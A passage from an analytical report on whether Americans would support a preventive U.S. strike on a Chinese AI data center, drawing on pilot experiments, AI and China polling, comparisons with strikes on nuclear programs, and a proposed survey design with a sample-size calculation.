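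No published survey or war game seems to have asked officials directly whether they would bomb a data center to stop an AI project. In the closest recent exercise, held on July 21, 2026 and described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees played the American side in a simulated crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The exercise was meant to improve American cyber defenses, so it provides little evidence of when its players would attack first. The war game Stokes recommends would be more useful, particularly if some teams saw polls showing public support and others saw polls showing opposition, as in the experiment on Israeli legislators.

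### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Iran's March 2026 attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf showed that a government will bomb commercial data centers, but they were retaliatory rather than preventive. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, which responded by attacking American property in countries allied with the United States. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop Amazon from training a particular model.

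Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centers will attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Such an attacker can choose whichever building is easiest to reach or most expensive to replace. Unlike a state trying to prevent AGI, it doesn't have to find the building where the training is taking place or persuade anyone that AGI is close.

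Military use of data centers gives an enemy another reason to attack them in wartime. Retired Air Force general David Deptula, quoted by Fortune (2026), calls data a "strategic asset" and expects data infrastructure to connect the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft, drones and satellites. A data center that helps aim missiles is a much more familiar kind of target than one that might produce a dangerous model in a year, so someone could support attacking the first but not the second.

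Polling Iranians the day after the Gulf attacks couldn't have measured public support for a preventive strike. Iranians were living through an air war, and their anger at the United States would have been hard to separate from any opinion about data centers. Polls taken after an American raid on an Iranian data center this winter would have a similar problem, because voters would mostly judge the raid as part of a war they already supported or opposed.

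## Would the public support striking data centers?

Most Americans would probably oppose bombing a Chinese data center to stop an AI project, but no major polling firm appears to have published a question about it. The direct evidence comes from two tiny pilot experiments. The rest is inference from polls on related subjects and from the nuclear cases.

### Two pilot experiments

The first pilot had 42 participants, all from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. It mainly tested whether thinking about a crisis changes how likely people think cooperation between the United States and China is. About half the participants, chosen at random, first read a scenario in which they were the American president. Their advisers report that a Chinese AI system has begun rapidly improving itself. China intends to give it control of many systems, including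 military ones, within days or weeks, and seems to be hiding what it is doing. The national security team recommends an immediate military strike. Of the participants who read the scenario, 38% authorized the strike.

If that was 8 people out of 21, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 59%, so the result is compatible with a small minority or a clear majority. The interval accounts only for chance error. Members of a LessWrong channel have thought about AI far more than most voters, and nobody knows whether that makes them more or less willing to bomb an AI project.

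Another pilot presented a similar crisis to 40 people in the United States, and 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike. If ten people from each side read the scenario, those figures represent nine conservatives and two liberals. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be between about 27 and 86 percentage points.

The wording of the scenario favors a strike in several ways:

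- The advisers are unanimous. Real advisers often disagree.
- No more reliable intelligence will arrive in time, so the respondent can't decide to wait and learn more.
- The Chinese breakthrough is a fact in the story. A real president would have to judge ambiguous signs of it.
- The strike is supposed to "neutralize the risk", and the scenario includes no casualties, no Chinese retaliation and no chance of failure. Poor odds of success greatly reduced support in the North Korea experiment.

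The wording of the advisers' proposal, however, lowers the figure. They want to use "all available capabilities", which could include nuclear weapons, and they never mention a data center. Someone could reject that proposal and still approve of firing a few cruise missiles at one data center. The North Korea experiment also found that people are more willing to approve of a president's strike than to choose one themselves, so asking respondents to play the president probably lowers the figure too.

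The scenario has no real president in it, so the split between conservatives and liberals doesn't come from conservatives following Trump's lead, at least not directly. Conservatives may be more hawkish or more afraid of China. Yet the two groups held statistically indistinguishable views on international cooperation over AI. Respondents in general also strongly agreed that no single country should have sole control of superintelligence, though most people would probably say that about any powerful technology. Wanting a treaty in normal times is compatible with ordering an attack in an emergency.

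### Support for banning or slowing AI

Americans are worried about AI and want its development to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

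Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depends heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

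Polls on North Korea showed the same pattern. A pollster who asked voters to choose only between bombing a Chinese data center and letting China build superintelligence would find much more support for bombing than one who also offered negotiations, export controls or sabotage.

In the same AIPI survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But the statement is about companies, which a government can regulate without using force. Even peaceful measures aimed abroad were less popular. Coordinating with allies on standards had 55% support and 26% opposition, one of the weaker results among the safety measures the institute tested.

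An earlier AIPI question is the most relevant to stopping other countries. In June 2024, the institute asked 1,040 Americans how the United States should use its lead in AI. Half said it should prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% said it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME.

The question specified enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" as the method, so respondents could choose the first answer without supporting the threats that MAIM relies on, even though it sounds like they did. The United States can impose these rules on American companies, but imposing them on Chinese companies would require China's agreement or some form of pressure, which the question didn't describe. Some respondents may have pictured a treaty or a ban on chip sales, and others may not have thought about enforcement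 at all. The only other option was to race ahead, so the first answer would have attracted anyone who disliked the idea of a race.

A fairer test would add the clause Pew once used in a question about Iran, "even if it means taking military action". No poll on AI appears to have included it.

#### Does fear of AI make people more willing to use force?

People who fear AI might support strikes to destroy a dangerous project, or they might oppose them because they are cautious and dislike military solutions in general. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide a little evidence against the second possibility. They surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI, from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, contrary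 to the researchers' expectation. Hawkish people were also more supportive.

Jungherr and his coauthors suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity, on the reasoning that if AI is dangerous, their own side needs to have it. That reasoning could lead someone to support attacking a rival's project, but it more naturally leads to building a bigger one at home. The survey measured support for using AI in war, so it can't show which people would prefer.

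### The race with China

Polls differ on how much Americans care who leads in AI. In a RAND survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interprets this as strong support for winning the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important in June 2026.

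Much of that gap comes from the different cutoffs the two organizations used. A 6 is just above the middle of RAND's scale, so respondents who chose it may think leadership is only somewhat important. About 44% of RAND's respondents chose a 9 or 10, almost the same as Pew's figure. The two polls suggest that a large minority care a great deal about leading and most of the rest care a bit.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI, which is more relevant to a strike. In response, 72% rated their concern 6 or higher, and 38% rated it 10. People who knew more about AI were no more worried than those who knew less, and RAND concludes that the concern comes from views about China in general. If so, a president arguing for a strike could draw on existing distrust of China but would still have to explain why AI was worth a war.

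Many Americans also think China is already ahead. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. A warning that China was about to take the lead would not shock voters who think it already has. They might see a strike as overdue, or reason that China has been ahead for some time and nothing terrible has happened.

When a rival develops a dangerous technology, Americans seem inclined to match it. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it, but support rose to 53% if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The poll didn't include preventive strikes, which are another response to the same fear. Still, the result suggests that a strike would have to compete with the popular alternative of building the technology first.

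There is some public support for international control of AI, but it is vague. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the RAND survey to study whom people would trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships were the most popular, even though the same sample had rated American leadership very important. People more worried about Chinese dominance leaned somewhat more toward the U.S. government and private firms.

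These answers fit the preference for international missions in the seven-country experiment. But people can trust a multinational body to run an AI system without wanting it to bomb one. The people most worried about China would probably be the first to support a strike, and they may also be the least interested in asking other countries for permission.

### Opposition to data centers at home

In the August 2026 survey described by ITIF, 46% of Americans opposed new data centers in their communities and 26% supported them, the lowest support for any of ten types of local development.

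There is some evidence that this opposition reflects hostility to AI, which a president might be able to redirect at China. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a June poll in which only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. Support for a ban also depended on the rules for the AI itself. In the AIPI survey, 57% chose a local ban over a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose it over one whose AI systems would have to follow safety and security requirements. The second option also included protections for workers, so worry about jobs could explain part of the drop.

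Other evidence suggests that people who oppose data centers are mostly reacting to the buildings rather than to AI. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. In addition, 29% of heavy AI users expected that effect to be negative, compared with 54% of people who never used AI, yet the two groups opposed a data center in their area at similar rates (60% and 64%).

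The groups most opposed to local data centers are also unlikely to support a strike, and may oppose a war with China. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of Democrats opposed local data centers, compared with 54% of Republicans, and adults under 30 were more opposed than any other age group. Democrats have also been far less supportive of bombing Iran than Republicans, and in Pew's survey only 26% of people under 30 thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 56% of those 65 and older.

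Local opposition might still matter, because voters who already think of data centers as ugly, power-hungry buildings may feel less sympathy for a bombed data center than for a bombed hospital or school. No poll has tested this.

### From an Iranian enrichment plant to a Chinese data center

Since there is little direct evidence, the best way to estimate support is to start with support for striking Iran's nuclear program and change one feature at a time. The table compares an American strike on a Chinese data center with one on an Iranian enrichment plant, both before any war has begun.

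| Feature | Likely effect on support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | Unclear, probably lower | Weak |
| Imminence | Lower | Weak |
| Civilian ownership | Lower, if voters know about it | Very weak |
| Casualties from the strike | Slightly higher | Moderate that the effect is small |
| Retaliation | Lower | Mixed |
| Party cues | Higher in the president's party, lower in the other | Strong for Iran, untested for AI |

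#### Threat and imminence

Americans ranked China as the greatest external threat in the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025). Nearly nine in ten Americans also think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

But an attack that uses AI could be a cyberattack or a drone strike, and neither requires superintelligence. The fear of an Iranian bomb is more specific. In July 2026, 82% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons. No pollster has asked a comparable question about China and superintelligence, which would be most useful if it asked whether people saw a critical threat rather than just a concern. China's AI program may frighten people as much as Iran's nuclear program does, even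 if their fear is less specific.

The timing is also harder to explain, because an AI project has no milestone as recognizable as a first bomb. GovAI (2019) reported that Americans saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence, machines that outperform people at nearly all economically important tasks, within ten years. People can expect a technology for years without feeling that any particular month is an emergency. Even for nuclear programs, though, no experiment has isolated the effect of imminence on support for strikes.

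#### Civilian ownership and casualties

Private companies own most large data centers, and the same building may house both AI training and a shopping website. Voters who knew this might see a strike as an attack on ordinary people's livelihoods. But they might not know it, just as many people who approved of the 1998 strikes may not have known that one target was a pharmaceutical plant. A president would have a strong incentive to call a Chinese data center a military AI site, and the public might accept that description for the first few days, when opinion matters most to the decision.

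A data center strike might kill fewer people than a strike on an enrichment plant, because data centers need few staff for their size and contain no uranium. That should raise support slightly, but a million extra deaths barely changed average support in the North Korea experiment, so saving a few hundred lives is unlikely to matter much. The exception might be a strike intended to kill researchers because their knowledge would survive the loss of a building. It would be harder to present the killing of civilian scientists as an attack on equipment.

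#### Retaliation

China can do far more damage to the United States than Iran can, and many Americans know it. Nearly two-thirds think China is at least as powerful as the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). But only 67% of Americans in the YouGov survey identified China as a country with nuclear weapons.

The North Korea evidence is mixed. In the experiment, putting American cities at risk didn't lower support for a strike, but that finding may not apply to China. The strike described to respondents was likely to destroy North Korea's ability to retaliate, so they could hope to escape the danger by attacking. Bombing a data center would leave China's entire nuclear arsenal intact, so whether American cities were hit would depend on what Chinese leaders decided to do.

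Fear of China doesn't rule out support for fighting it. In late 2025, 60% of Americans said they would support committing U.S. forces if China invaded Taiwan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025). Defending Taiwan would carry at least as great a risk of nuclear war as striking a data center. If support for a strike were much lower than 60%, the lack of a Chinese attack would be a more likely explanation than fear alone.

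#### Party cues

AI safety is not yet a partisan issue. In the AIPI survey, 83–84% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters without a party line to follow may be easier for a president to persuade, as Republicans were in June 2025.

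A strike would probably end the parties' agreement on safety. They already differ on competition with China. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership very or extremely important. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so a strike he ordered would initially face skepticism outside his own party.

Public support would also depend on the president's reason for the strike. Trump has resisted slowing American AI development because China might gain an advantage. Bombing a Chinese project to stay ahead would fit that position, and Republicans could support it without changing their views. Trump would find it harder to win support for bombing it to enforce a worldwide limit on AI, though some Democrats might find that reason easier to accept.

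#### A rough estimate

China is a stronger opponent than Iran or North Korea, and the danger from a data center is less familiar than the danger from a nuclear program. In an ordinary poll taken before a crisis, support for a unilateral American strike on a Chinese data center would therefore probably be below the 40% that the Chicago Council found for North Korea in 2017, though this is a guess. Support could be higher if the poll described a scenario as one-sided as those in the pilots, or if a real strike ended within a night.

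### An experiment that could answer the question

The missing experiment is fairly easy to design. Researchers would tell respondents about a country with a weapons-relevant program and randomly vary three things:

- The facility is either a uranium enrichment plant or an AI data center.
- The country is either Iran or Saudi Arabia.
- The evidence of danger is either strong, with American and allied intelligence agencies in agreement, or weak, with the agencies divided.

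That makes eight versions. China is not on the list because it has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so a story in which a new enrichment plant gives it the bomb would make no sense. Two more groups could read about a Chinese data center, one with strong evidence and one with weak. Iran and Saudi Arabia work better for comparing the facilities because neither has nuclear weapons, and Americans view the two countries differently. In YouGov's July survey, 69% were concerned about Saudi Arabia having nuclear weapons, fewer than were concerned about Iran having them. Neither country is a leader in AI, so the researchers should check whether respondents found the story believable. They might also have to wait until the war with Iran is over.

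Everything else should stay the same across the ten versions, including the deaths the strike would cause, its odds of success and the time until the danger arrives. The danger needs the most care, because if the enrichment plant leads to a bomb and the data center leads to human extinction, the experiment would compare two catastrophes instead of two facilities. Both programs could instead be expected to give the country a decisive military advantage within six months. People who might advise a president also seem to fear this kind of danger more. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners for their top three AI threats, 72% included misuse by adversaries, while 39% included humans gradually ceding control to AI. A later experiment could test the fear of losing control of AI, which has no close nuclear equivalent.

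A survey on striking data centers should ask respondents whether they would prefer a strike and whether they would approve if the president ordered one anyway. It should then ask them to choose from a list that includes negotiations, sanctions and a cyberattack, because support for a strike might fall sharply when there are other options.

#### How many people it would need

Suppose the true figures are 43% support for striking the enrichment plant and 35% for striking the data center. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which statisticians call 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of people needed in each group is

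*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.842 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.35 and *p*₂ = 0.43:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2451) / 0.0064 ≈ 580

In the pilots, about 20 people read each scenario, far fewer than the 580 needed. The experiment has ten groups, so it would need 5,800 people in total. That is a lot for an ordinary poll but feasible for academic researchers, who surveyed about 21,000 people for the seven-country experiment.

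The eight main groups would include 4,640 of those people. Comparing all the enrichment-plant versions with all the data-center versions would put 2,320 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. The sample could also show whether strong evidence raises support for one kind of strike more than the other, if the two effects differ by at least 8 points.

Online surveys often need more people than the formula suggests, because giving some respondents extra weight to make the sample resemble the population reduces precision. AIPI's 2026 survey had a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. If the loss of precision were as large here, each group would need nearly 1,100 people. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by recruiting a balanced sample and comparing the groups without weights.

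The most useful result would probably be how much the evidence changes support. If strong evidence raised support for striking a data center to the level for an enrichment plant, the main obstacle would be convincing people of the danger, which a government could try to do by releasing intelligence. If the gap stayed the same, people would be objecting to the target itself, and better intelligence wouldn't help much. Researchers should repeat the experiment every year or so, since opinion about AI infrastructure can change a lot in a few months.
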